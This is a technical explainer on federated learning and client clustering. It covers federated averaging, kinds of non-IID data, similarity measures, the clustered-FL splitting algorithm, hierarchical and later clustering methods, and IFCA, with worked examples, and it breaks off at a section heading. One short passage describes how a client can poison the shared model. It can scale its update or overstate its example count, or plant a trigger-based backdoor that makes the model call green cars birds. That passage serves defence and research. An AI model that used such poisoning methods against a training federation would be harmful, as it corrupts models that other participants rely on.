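# Client clustering in federated learning and its use for monitoring and explaining training

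## How federated learning works and what the server can see

Federated learning trains a single machine learning model on data that stays with many separate holders, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. A central server sends the current model to the clients, which train it on their own data and send back only the result of that training. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, a 2016 paper by McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, introduced the term with phones in mind. The best training data for a phone keyboard is everything its owner types, including passwords, and few owners would want to upload that.

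The arrangement keeps the data private, but it also limits what engineers can see when training goes wrong. If they held all the data in one place, they could look at misclassified examples, check the labels and search for outliers. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists finding a private substitute for these checks as a major open problem. Client clustering is one attempt at a substitute. It groups clients by the similarity of what they send back, or by how well a given model fits them. The groups are then used to train separate models, find faulty or hostile clients, or explain how training unfolds.

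### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper. In 2024 Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, still ranked it and its variants among the most popular algorithms in working systems. It proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks some of the available clients and sends them the global model $w_t$, which is a long list of numbers, the model's parameters. (A small network for recognising handwritten digits in the 2016 experiments has 199,210 of them.)

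Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples. It divides them into batches, and for each batch $b$ it moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss $\ell$, the measure of the model's error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After one or more passes through its data the client has a model of its own, $w_{t+1}^k$. Its update is the difference between that model and the one it received:

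$$\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$$

The server then averages the clients' models, giving each a weight in proportion to its number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples among the clients in that round. The weights add up to one, so averaging the models and averaging the updates come to the same thing. A hospital with 9,000 scans pulls the result three times as hard as a hospital with 3,000.

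If every client takes a single step on its whole dataset, the update is the client's gradient times $-\eta$, and the round amounts to one step of gradient descent on the pooled data. McMahan and colleagues had clients take many steps instead, because phones have spare computing power but slow connections. This cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with the single-step version. With many steps, the update is the total change in the model's weights rather than a gradient, and two clients with similar data can produce somewhat different updates.

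Whether averaging the parameters of neural networks produces a good model can depend on where their training started. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. When the networks started from different random parameters, the average was a bad model. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging meets this second condition because all clients in a round start from the same $w_t$. The shared start also makes client updates comparable for clustering, since they are all displacements from the same point.

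### What reaches the server

*A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (Ben Ali, El-Rifai and colleagues, 2025) explains that in plain federated averaging each client discloses only its trained parameters and its number of examples. The parameters can still reveal information about the client's data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model with one input for each word in the dictionary. If a client sends the gradient over all its text, the nonzero entries reveal exactly which words the user typed. Sums of many gradients from a dense network are harder to attack, but attacks remain possible. Clustering by updates relies on the same leakage, because updates with no trace of the clients' data could not reveal which clients are alike.

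Many servers now receive less than this. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, lets the server see only the sum of the updates. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest system, in which phones upload encrypted training data to protected hardware. Training takes place there, and the operator can view only the anonymised results. Grouping clients by their updates, in its basic form, needs the older arrangement, in which the server can see each client's update.

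### Phones and institutions

How much a server can learn about a client also depends on how often that client takes part in training, which differs greatly between the two main uses of federated learning. For groups of institutions, Avent and colleagues give a range of 2 to 100 clients. The server can address each institution by name, and each can take part in every round. Fleets of phones could in principle include up to ten billion devices. The server cannot address a particular phone, 5% or more of the phones in a round are expected to drop out, and a given phone will probably take part only once in training a model.

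Google's keyboard figures are a little less extreme. For a Japanese language model, Daly, Xiao and colleagues report 3,000 rounds over 38 days on the older system, with 6,500 devices a round. About 35.5 million devices were available at some point and 8.5 million contributed, an average of a little over two rounds each. In the training of an English model, a device could join at most 8 of the first 5,000 rounds, with at least 561 rounds between one appearance and the next. The global model changes in that time, so a phone's two updates start from different versions of it.

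When the clients are institutions, they usually all take part in every round. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) describes the usual procedure: all clients download the model, train it and upload their results, and the next round starts only once every client has reported. The groups can be very small. According to Dana-Farber, the Cancer AI Alliance consists of four American cancer centres: Dana-Farber itself, Fred Hutch, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Fred Hutch (2026) reports that the alliance is trying out eight projects on de-identified clinical data. Science News, in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, reports that five companies have joined to train that model on their proprietary data. Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people with experience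 of such projects and found that adoption was still limited, more by a lack of trust, incentives and legal clarity than by a lack of better algorithms.

Even when the same clients take part throughout training, the server may receive few updates from each. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) found that their fraud detector converged within a few rounds, so a bank that took part in every round would have sent only a handful of updates. In a federation of four hospitals, a cluster may well contain only one hospital.

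### Four ways for clients' data to differ

Statisticians call data independent and identically distributed, or IID, when every example comes from the same distribution and none depends on the others. Clients' data are almost never IID. A phone holds one person's messages, for example, and a hospital holds the records of patients from one district. In the federated learning literature, "non-IID" mostly means that client datasets do not all come from the same distribution.

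McMahan and colleagues compare $F_k(w)$, the average loss of model $w$ on client $k$'s data, with $f(w)$, its average loss on all clients' data. If the examples were distributed to clients at random, $F_k$ would equal $f$ in expectation, and training on any one client's data would be a noisy version of training on all the data. With non-IID data, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$, so a step that helps one client may hurt another.

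Avent and colleagues classify the differences between clients' data by factoring client $i$'s joint distribution over features $x$ (the inputs) and labels $y$ (the right answers). This distribution equals both $P_i(x)\,P_i(y \mid x)$ and $P_i(y)\,P_i(x \mid y)$, and any of the four factors can vary from client to client.

| What differs | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Features | $P_i(x)$ | People write the same words with thicker or thinner strokes |
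| Labels | $P_i(y)$ | Kangaroos are common in Australian photographs and rare in others |
| Labels given features | $P_i(y \mid x)$ | Two people type the same opening words and go on differently |
| Features given labels | $P_i(x \mid y)$ | A parked car in winter is under snow in one region and bare in another |

These kinds need different remedies. If only the handwriting differs, a given stroke has the same correct reading for everyone, and one global model may be enough. But if two people continue the same words differently, no single model can suit both from those words alone. The names for the four kinds are inconsistent. Ben Ali and colleagues found similar things called "concept drift" in one paper and "concept shift" in another. Here, drift means only that the data on a client change over time.

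Real datasets probably mix all four, and clients also hold very unequal amounts of data. Phones train when they are idle and charging, which is mostly at night, so the clients available at any given hour come disproportionately from certain longitudes. Since researchers can't look at real clients' data to check a clustering, they usually create sharply separated groups themselves. They give some clients upright digits and others the same digits rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or they swap labels on some clients.

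### Measuring similarity and forming groups

To group clients by their updates, a server needs a number for how alike two updates are. Two measures dominate. Cosine similarity compares directions:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Euclidean distance, $\lVert a - b \rVert$, is the length of the straight line between updates $a$ and $b$. Suppose a model has two parameters and four clients send the updates A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3), C = (−3, −4) and D = (6, 8).

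| Pair | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 | √2 ≈ 1.4 |
| A and D | 50 / (5 × 10) = 1 | 5 |
| A and C | −25 / (5 × 5) = −1 | 10 |

A's closest match is D by cosine similarity and B by distance. D is fairly far from A on the second measure. Which measure is better depends on why D is twice as long. In federated averaging, a client with twice as many examples takes twice as many local steps per round, so D's client may have the same sort of data as A's, but more of it. Cosine similarity is the better guide in that case. But D's client could also have deliberately doubled its update to gain more influence over the average, and cosine similarity would not reveal that. If A and C come from clients with equal amounts of data, and no other clients take part in the round, the two updates cancel and the global model does not change.

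The formulas carry over unchanged to models with millions of parameters. General-purpose clustering algorithms then turn the numbers into groups:

- K-means starts from a chosen number of groups, $k$, and a provisional centre for each. It assigns every update to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle.
- Hierarchical clustering starts with every client on its own and keeps merging the two closest groups. A linkage rule defines the distance between groups (between their nearest members, for instance), and a threshold decides when to stop.
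- Density-based clustering, of which DBSCAN is the best-known version, joins updates that have enough neighbours within a set radius. It leaves isolated updates outside every group.

For the four updates, the best two-group k-means solution under Euclidean distance puts A, B and D together and C alone. With three groups, D is also on its own. DBSCAN with a radius of 2 and a minimum of two updates per neighbourhood groups A with B and treats C and D as outliers. Hierarchical clustering merges A and B first if it uses Euclidean distance, but A and D first if it uses cosine. All of these are legitimate groupings of the same four updates. Ben Ali and colleagues note that every method they reviewed has some setting that directly or indirectly influences the number of groups, and that nobody can observe the true number of distributions among the clients.

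### Poisoning and backdoors

C might be an honest client with unusual data, or it might be an attacker. Poisoning means corrupting the global model through false training data or false updates. False updates give an attacker more freedom, since it can skip the training and compute whatever numbers would have the desired effect. Plain federated averaging does little to stop this. A client with a tenth of the weight can compensate by sending ten times the displacement it wants. It can also increase its weight by overstating its number of examples, because the server relies on the client's own count.

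Some attackers want to make the model worse, while others want to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model classifies ordinary pictures correctly but labels a green car a bird if the mark is present. The trigger can also be something already in the picture, so that the model labels every green car a bird without any added mark. Because the backdoor barely changes overall accuracy, a server that monitors only accuracy will miss it. An attacker with one phone may get only a single round to try this, whereas a hostile member of a small consortium can try in every round and adjust the attack each time.

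Researchers have responded to differences between clients in four ways. In most of the work that Ben Ali and colleagues survey, researchers argue that groups of clients should have their own models. An early example is Sattler, Müller and Samek's 2019 method, which repeatedly splits clients in two by the direction of their updates. Security researchers group clients to expose hostile ones. Other researchers propose comparing the behaviour of the clients' models instead of their parameters, as a method called FLIS does when it groups clients by their models' predictions on a public dataset. The engineers behind the large phone systems have mostly built systems in which nobody inspects an individual client. Daly, Eichner and colleagues warn that a dishonest or compromised provider could analyse single updates to infer private details about the people behind them, and a server that can cluster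 its clients' updates has what it needs to do so.

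## Grouping clients by the direction of their updates

A server that receives individual updates can compare their directions. Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019) made the main argument for doing so in *Clustered Federated Learning*, where they showed that once training has settled, the directions of the updates separate clients who can share a model from clients who can't. The server needs only the clients' ordinary updates and doesn't have to know the number of groups in advance. Ben Ali and colleagues regard most later methods that cluster clients on the server as refinements of this one.

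### Congruent and incongruent clients

Plain federated averaging is based on the assumption that one model can fit every client's data. Sattler and colleagues call clients congruent if this is true, meaning that a single setting of the parameters locally minimizes every client's expected loss. Otherwise the clients are incongruent.

Clients with very different data can still be congruent. If one hospital sees mostly fractures and another mostly pneumonia, a large enough network can learn to recognise both. Incongruence has two sources. Clients may disagree about the right answer for the same input, as when users jointly train a model to recognise attractive faces and half of them like glasses while the other half don't. Or the model may be too small to fit everyone, which could happen if teenagers and elderly people train a simple next-word model on their messages. (The 2019 paper also counts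 hostile clients as a special case of incongruence, and others have used the same splits to isolate them.)

Congruence therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and the same clients may be incongruent for a small network but congruent for a larger one. It is useful to know whether clients are congruent for a given model before splitting them up, because each group loses the benefit of the other's data. A measure of how different their datasets are would not show this.

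### Two groups pull in opposite directions

Suppose that every client's data come from one of two distributions, and that each client has enough data for its average loss to match the expected loss on its distribution, $R_1$ or $R_2$. The average loss over all clients' data is then

$$f(w) = a_1 R_1(w) + a_2 R_2(w)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares of the examples that the two groups hold. Training settles at a point $w^*$ where the gradient of $f$ is zero:

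$$a_1 \nabla R_1(w^*) + a_2 \nabla R_2(w^*) = 0$$

One possibility is that both gradients are zero. Training has then found a model that suits both groups, and the clients are congruent. If the gradients are not zero, they have to cancel:

$$\nabla R_1(w^*) = -\frac{a_2}{a_1} \nabla R_2(w^*)$$

The two groups' updates point in exactly opposite directions, so the updates of two clients have a cosine similarity of 1 if the clients are in the same group and −1 if they are in different groups. The server can pick any client and sort the others into the two groups by whether their similarity to it is positive or negative.

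Suppose 20 clients have equal amounts of data, with 15 in one group and 5 in the other. Then $a_1 = 3/4$ and $a_2 = 1/4$, so each minority client's gradient must be three times as long as a majority client's. For example, suppose the model has a single parameter $w$, and the loss is $w^2/2$ for each majority client and $(w-4)^2/2$ for each minority client. The majority's loss is lowest at $w = 0$, the minority's at $w = 4$, and the average loss at $w = 1$. There, the gradient is 1 for each of the 15 majority clients and −3 for each of the 5 minority clients, so the total is zero. Of the 190 pairs of clients, 115 are within a group and have a similarity of 1, while the other 75 have a similarity of −1.

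Earlier in training, the two groups' updates may point in the same direction. If this model starts at $w = 10$, the gradients are 10 for the majority and 6 for the minority, so every pair of clients has a similarity of 1 and the server places them all in one group. The groups separate only once $w$ falls below 4.

The argument mostly holds for federated averaging, where clients send updates instead of gradients. When the global model stops changing, the weighted updates must sum to zero, just as the gradients do. Sattler and colleagues add that with a smooth loss and a low learning rate, an update points in roughly the same direction as the negative gradient.

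However, opposed gradients at $w^*$ do not prove that the clients are incongruent. Clients are congruent if any suitable shared model exists, and opposed gradients show only that training has not found one at $w^*$. The loss of a neural network usually has many stationary points, so another run might have ended at a better one. Splitting the clients may still help them in that case.

### Noise and more than two groups

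Real clients have limited data, so the gradient $\nabla F_i$ that client $i$ computes differs from the true gradient $\nabla R$ for its distribution. The noise ratio compares the length of this error with the length of the true gradient:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\lVert \nabla R(w^*) - \nabla F_i(w^*) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla R(w^*) \rVert}$$

The separation theorem of Sattler and colleagues applies if this ratio is below 1 for every client. With two groups, any two clients $i$ and $j$ from the same group then have a similarity of at least $H_{ij}$, and there is a way to divide the clients in two so that any pair from opposite sides has a similarity of at most $-H_{ij}$, where

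$$H_{ij} = -\gamma_i \gamma_j + \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\,\sqrt{1-\gamma_j^2}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.5 for every client, $H$ is −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5. An error half as long as the true gradient can turn it by at most 30 degrees, so the updates of two clients from the same group are at most 60 degrees apart (a cosine of at least 0.5). Clients from different groups have true gradients 180 degrees apart, which leaves their updates at least 120 degrees apart (a cosine of at most −0.5).

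The separation gap is the lowest similarity between clients in the same true group minus the highest similarity between clients on opposite sides of the best two-way split. In this example, the gap is at least 1. Whenever it is positive, the server can split the clients without dividing any true group by choosing the split that minimizes the highest similarity between the two sides.

The noise ratio also depends on group sizes. Suppose every client's sampling error has length 0.6 in the 15-and-5 example. The ratio is 0.6 for the majority but only 0.2 for the minority, whose gradients are longer. With 19 clients against 1, the same one-parameter model settles at $w = 0.2$, where the majority's gradient is 0.2 and the lone client's is −3.8. The majority's noise ratio rises to 3, well outside the theorem's range. The lone client is easy to identify from the length of its update, but the directions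 of the other 19 updates are mostly noise, so a split may put those clients in different clusters.

With $k$ groups the gradients no longer have to be exactly opposed. They still have to cancel, so they can't all lie in one half of the space. It follows that the server can always divide the groups in two so that the true gradients on one side are at least $180/(k-1)$ degrees from those on the other. That is 90 degrees for three groups and 60 for four. Noise can use up this margin. If all clients have the same $\gamma$, the theorem guarantees a correct split only when

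$$\gamma < \sin\left(\frac{45^\circ}{k-1}\right)$$

The limit is 0.71 for two groups, 0.38 for three, 0.26 for four and 0.09 for ten.

These are worst cases, in which every error turns a gradient in the most harmful direction. When Sattler and colleagues drew random gradients and errors in 100 dimensions, with three clients per group, the split was almost always correct, even with more than ten groups and noise ratios above 1. Random errors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another and to the gradients, so they rarely bring two groups together. Real clients' errors may be less random, for example if several clients lack the same kind of data.

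### The splitting algorithm

The server begins with all clients in one cluster and applies the following steps to each cluster in turn:

1. It runs federated averaging until the average of the clients' updates is shorter than a threshold $\varepsilon_1$, which means that the shared model has almost stopped changing.
2. It looks at the longest individual update. If this is shorter than a second threshold, $\varepsilon_2$, the model already suits every client and the cluster stays whole.
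3. Otherwise it computes the cosine similarity of every pair of clients. It joins the most similar pair, then the next most similar, and so on until only two groups remain.
4. It checks that the two groups are far enough apart to trust the split.
5. It trains each group separately, starting from the model they shared, and returns to step 1.

The two length tests distinguish a model that fits every client from a stalemate between clients. The average update is close to zero in both cases. If the model fits every client, the individual updates also shrink, and their directions would be meaningless. In a stalemate, the individual updates stay long but cancel out when averaged.

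The check in step 4 is necessary because the server can't compute the separation gap, which depends on the true groups. It can only compute the highest similarity across its own split, $\alpha$. The person running the training has to supply an upper limit on the noise ratio, $\gamma_{\max}$, and the server accepts the split if

$$\gamma_{\max} < \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{2}}$$

The split passes for any assumed noise ratio up to 0.87 if the two most similar clients on opposite sides have a similarity of −0.5, but only up to 0.22 if their similarity is 0.9. The user therefore doesn't have to choose the number of clusters, but does have to choose three other settings, including two length thresholds whose right values depend on the model and the learning rate.

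Separating a population into four true groups takes three correct splits. Each split requires training until the models converge again, so the method uses many rounds. The server keeps the original model throughout, so clients can return to it if accuracy falls. Sattler and colleagues therefore argue that splitting can never leave clients worse off than ordinary federated learning, but this only works if someone measures accuracy on the clients' own test data.

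The splits form a tree, with the global model at the root and the most specialised models at the ends of the branches. At each fork, the server stores the model and the updates that clients sent just before the split. A client that joins later trains the root model on its own data and sends the resulting update. The server compares this with the stored updates and sends the client down the branch that contains the closest match. This repeats at each fork until the client reaches the end of a branch. A client with too little data for a specialised model could instead use one of the more general models along the way.

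### The 2019 experiments

Sattler and colleagues tested the method on 20 clients in four equal groups. In the simplest tests, each group swapped two labels, so one group might label every 1 as a 7 and every 7 as a 1. All the groups had similar inputs, but the correct labels differed between groups.

After 50 rounds of training, about 20 examples per client were enough for a correct first split on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, needed about 500. In a second test, with 100 examples per client on MNIST and 1,500 on CIFAR-10, the first split was correct after about 10 rounds, long before training had settled. Updates from three passes through the data separated the groups better than exact gradients did. The theory doesn't explain this, but it is convenient because clients send updates anyway.

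Another test checked whether the method leaves congruent clients together. One client held the digits 0 to 4 and the other the digits 5 to 9. Over 1,000 rounds, both the average update and the longer of the two individual updates shrank towards zero. A single network could learn all ten digits, so the length test correctly left the clients together. When two clients had swapped labels instead, the average update also went to zero, but the longer individual update levelled off and even grew. This contrast is probably the best evidence that the method detects conflict between clients rather than just differences in their data.

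To test whether splitting improves the models, the researchers gave each of the four groups its own random reordering of the CIFAR-10 labels. No single model could do well for all four groups, since the same kind of picture had different correct labels in different groups. Accuracy stalled at around 20% after 50 rounds. The first split separated out one group, whose accuracy immediately rose by 25%. After two more splits, at rounds 100 and 150, all clients had accuracies close to 60%.

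A test on the AG News corpus was somewhat more natural. Each client held articles on one of four topics (world news, sport, business, or science and technology) and trained a small network to predict the next word. The shared model stalled at a perplexity of about 43. Perplexity is roughly the number of words still plausible as the next one, so lower is better. The server split the clients at rounds 30, 60 and 90, and the resulting groups matched the four topics. By round 100 every client's perplexity was below 36, compared with 42 for a single model trained for the same number of rounds.

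Both results fit the theory well, but the clients had equal amounts of data and belonged to four clearly distinct groups of equal size. The tests provide little evidence about clients whose data vary gradually.

### Clustering once, from the bottom up

In *Federated learning with hierarchical clustering of local updates*, Briggs, Fan and Andras (2020) proposed a procedure that uses fewer resources. The server trains one model for a few rounds, then collects an update from every client and applies hierarchical clustering once, merging clusters until the distance between them exceeds a threshold. The clients in each cluster then train their own shared model for the rest of the run.

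The splitting algorithm also uses hierarchical clustering, since it joins the most similar pairs until two groups remain (with the nearest-member linkage rule). Briggs and colleagues changed the timing and the stopping rule. They clustered the clients without waiting for the model to settle or testing whether the clients were congruent. They also tried other measures of distance, including Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two updates parameter by parameter.

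The experiments compared three kinds of non-IID data. In the first, 100 clients each held only two of the ten digits. In the second, 100 clients formed four groups with swapped labels. The third was FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, with one client for each of 367 writers. The table gives the percentage of clients whose model reached a target accuracy after 50 rounds, 99% for the first two and 80% for FEMNIST. Each figure is for the best linkage rule.

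| Data | No clustering | Cosine | Euclidean | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits per client | about 44 | 56 | 89 | 92 |
| Swapped labels | 0 | 79 | 77 | 59 |
| One writer per client | about 50 | 40 | 52 | 54 |

Cosine similarity performed best where clients disagreed about labels, the situation the 2019 theory describes. A single model could reach only 80% accuracy there. If each of four groups swaps the labels of a different pair of digits, the shared model learns the labels that the other three groups use for that pair, so it gets two digits in ten wrong for every client. With clustering, average accuracy rose to about 99%.

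The result for clients with two digits each is harder to explain, because the 2019 tests suggest that such clients are congruent and should stay together, yet splitting them doubled the share that reached the target. The likely reason is that each client's test data contained only its own two digits, so a model for clients who all hold 2s and 7s only has to distinguish those two. Average accuracy after 50 rounds was about the same with and without clustering, so the benefit was that more clients reached the high target, and reached it sooner.

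FEMNIST is the most realistic of the three, and clustering hardly helped there. Across runs that varied when clustering took place and the share of clients in each round, 12 of the 15 completed runs ended at 74% to 78% accuracy, close to the result without clustering. The other three collapsed to 32%, 17% and 5%. Handwriting varies gradually between people, so there may have been no useful groups to find. The figures in the table also somewhat overstate the benefit of clustering, because Briggs and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported the best result for each combination of settings.

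They recommend Manhattan distance when nobody knows how the clients differ. But it was the only measure in their comparison that split clients with IID data, and the split slightly reduced accuracy. Their clustering step requires an update from every client on the same version of the model, which makes it nearly impossible to use with large fleets of phones.

### What later work changed

Much of the later research tries to make clustering mistakes reversible. Once the splitting method separates two clients, they never train together again. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case in which this goes wrong. Client 1 has the gradient $x$ and client 2 has $x - 1/2$. Client 3's gradient is $x$ or $x - 1$ with equal probability, which averages to $x - 1/2$, so client 3 belongs with client 2.

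The average loss is lowest at $x = 1/3$. (The paper gives 1/4, but this error doesn't affect the argument.) At that point, client 1's gradient is 1/3, client 2's is −1/6, and client 3's is either 1/3 or −2/3. Half the time, client 3's gradient points the same way as client 1's, and the split permanently separates client 3 from client 2. Client 3 has a noise ratio of 3, so the separation theorem doesn't cover this case, but the server can't detect this. The two sides have a similarity of exactly −1, and the split passes the check for any noise limit below 1.

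Werner and colleagues propose regrouping the clients in every round, so that a wrong grouping in one round need not persist. Each client keeps its own model, all the other clients compute their gradients on it, and the client averages only the gradients that are close to its own. This requires a lot of communication, since 20 clients would have to exchange 380 gradients in each round.

Kim, Kim and de Veciana (2024), in *Clustered Federated Learning via Gradient-based Partitioning*, reduce the noise by averaging over time. Their method, CFL-GP, maintains several models and periodically sends one of them to all clients. The server adds each client's gradient to a running average, gradually building a record of how the client responds to every model. It then compresses these records and clusters them with k-means, and clients can change groups each time it repeats the clustering. If the noise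 follows a normal distribution, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of misplaced clients falls in proportion to the number of iterations. Kim and colleagues point out that earlier methods lack this guarantee, because more rounds of training do not necessarily make their clusters more accurate. Unlike the splitting method, CFL-GP requires the number of clusters to be chosen in advance.

Other researchers have tried to compare fewer parameters. The image network VGG16 has 138 million weights, and a server with 1,000 clients would have to compare almost 500,000 pairs of updates of that size. In *FedClust*, Islam, Javaherian and colleagues (2024) trained VGG16 on ten clients, five with one set of labels and five with another, and measured the distances between their models layer by layer. The distances clearly separated the two groups in the final layer but not in the early convolutional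 layers. Their method therefore collects only the final layer from each client, after a short period of local training, and clusters the clients before federated training begins. Kim and colleagues found that their clustering still worked when clients compressed their gradients more than a hundredfold. Ben Ali and colleagues found that applied papers overwhelmingly cluster clients on metadata, such as summary statistics of their data, instead of updates, which takes fewer resources but reveals more about the clients.

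Methods still differ in when they cluster clients. Zuziak, Pellungrini and Rinzivillo (2025), in *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption*, cluster by the cosine distance between updates at the first sign that the global model is converging. With density-based algorithms, they report better clusters than earlier methods produce, though the clients in their tests differed only in which labels they had and in what proportions. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) uses a simpler rule, in which the server waits three ordinary rounds and then links any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. Each connected set of clients becomes a cluster. Three rounds may well be too few for conflicts to show, as the model that started at $w = 10$ illustrates.

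In recent comparisons, the original splitting method usually performs worse than its successors. In *FedDAG*, Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. In one setting, groups of clients labelled the same kinds of pictures differently. In the other, each client held only two of the ten classes, in unequal amounts. PACFL compares compact summaries of the clients' input data, and FedDAG combines such summaries with the directions of updates.

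| Method | Accuracy with conflicting labels (%) | Accuracy with two classes per client (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 42.9 | 42.0 |
| Splitting method | 61.5 | 68.7 |
| CFL-GP | 66.7 | 85.3 |
| PACFL | 59.8 | 86.9 |
| FedDAG | 69.9 | 90.8 |

Islam and colleagues also gave each client two classes of CIFAR-10, and the splitting method scored 51.9%, barely above federated averaging's 50.3%. Their own method reached 95.8%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the splitting method scored 41.3%, below federated averaging's 53.7%. Returning to the shared model should have prevented this shortfall. The two papers divided up the classes differently, and Islam and colleagues had only 10 clients take part in each round, whereas the 2019 algorithm is designed to use an update from every client.

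The tests with two classes per client also reward almost any specialised model, whether or not the method has found incongruent clients. In the CIFAR-10 test by Islam and colleagues, clients that trained alone reached 79.7% accuracy, far more than the shared model, because telling two classes apart is much easier than telling ten apart. A method that correctly keeps congruent clients together will score badly, even if one model could in fact learn all ten classes.

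Conflicting labels are a fairer test of the 2019 argument. In that test, the splitting method beat federated averaging by almost 19 percentage points and slightly outperformed PACFL. It also slightly outperformed PACFL on the two other image datasets that Pramanik and colleagues used. PACFL ignores labels, so it can't distinguish two clients who have the same pictures but label them differently. Their updates differ because the gradient depends on both the picture and the label.

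## Grouping clients by which model fits them best

Clients can also be grouped by which of several models fits them best. The server sends all the models to each client, which tests them on its own data and trains the one with the lowest loss. Clients that train the same model form a cluster, so the server doesn't need to compare updates. Like updates, losses depend on labels as well as inputs, so this approach can also separate clients whose labels conflict.

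Two teams proposed this approach independently in 2020. Ghosh, Yin and colleagues called their version the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA) in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues called theirs HypCluster in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*.

### One round of IFCA

The person running the training chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the server starts with $k$ different models, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_k$. Each round has four steps:

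1. The server picks some clients and sends them all $k$ models.
2. Client $i$ computes $F_i(\theta_j)$, the average loss of each model $j$ on its own data, and chooses the model with the lowest loss.
3. The client trains that model and returns the result, along with the number of the model it chose.
4. The server updates each model with the results from the clients that chose it.

IFCA comes in two forms, which differ in the last two steps. In gradient averaging, the client computes a single gradient $g_i$ for its chosen model. The server then applies

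$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \frac{\gamma}{m} \sum_{i \text{ chose } j} g_i$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $m$ is the number of clients. In model averaging, the client takes several training steps, as in federated averaging, and returns the whole model. The server replaces $\theta_j$ with the average of the models it receives from the clients that chose $j$.

Suppose there are three clients and two models, and each model has a single parameter $\theta$. The loss is $\theta^2/2$ for client A, $(\theta-1)^2/2$ for B and $(\theta-6)^2/2$ for C. The models' parameters start at 2 and 4.

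| Client | Loss of model 1 ($\theta = 2$) | Loss of model 2 ($\theta = 4$) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | Model 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 4.5 | Model 1 |
| C | 8 | 2 | Model 2 |

The gradients at the chosen models are 2 for A, 1 for B and −2 for C. With gradient averaging and a step size of 0.5, model 1 moves to 2 − (0.5/3) × 3 = 1.5 and model 2 moves to 4 + (0.5/3) × 2 ≈ 4.33. With model averaging and two local steps of size 0.5, A returns 0.5, B returns 1.25 and C returns 5.5. Model 1 becomes 0.875, the average of A's and B's results, and model 2 becomes 5.5. Model 2 moves much less under gradient averaging, partly because the server divides the sum of its gradients by three even though only C chose it. Small clusters learn slowly under gradient averaging unless the step size is larger.

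If the rounds continue, A and B keep choosing model 1, which settles at 0.5, while model 2 settles at 6. The procedure is essentially k-means with models as the centres and loss as the distance. It shares k-means's weakness that the result depends on where the centres start.

### What the convergence proof assumes

Ghosh and colleagues proved that IFCA finds the right models if it starts close enough to them. They assume that the clients belong to $k$ groups, that $k$ is known, and that all clients in a group draw their data from the same distribution. Let $\theta_j^*$ be the best model for group $j$, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the best models of any two groups. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere and has a single minimum. Every starting model must satisfy

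$$\lVert \theta_j^{(0)} - \theta_j^* \rVert \le \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{L}}\,\Delta$$

where $\lambda$ and $L$ are lower and upper limits on the curvature of each group's expected loss. If the curvature is the same in every direction, the right model for a client starts at most $\Delta/4$ from that client's optimum, and any other model is at least $3\Delta/4$ away. The wrong model's excess loss is then at least nine times the right model's, so most clients choose correctly despite the noise in their data.

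From there, each round multiplies the distance to the best models by at most $1 - p\lambda/8L$, plus a small error, where $p$ is the smallest group's share of the clients. With four equal groups and equal curvature, the distance shrinks by at least 3% a round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the final error is about $1/\sqrt{mn} + 1/n$ for $m$ clients with $n$ examples each. Even if the groups were known in advance, no algorithm could do better than about $1/\sqrt{mn}$, so IFCA is close to optimal if each client has at least as many examples as there are clients.

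The proof covers only gradient averaging, with every client taking part and using fresh data in each round. It requires the groups to be far enough apart for the amount of data available. It also assumes good starting models and strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Ghosh and colleagues left the problem of finding good starting models to future work.

### Rotated digits and photographs

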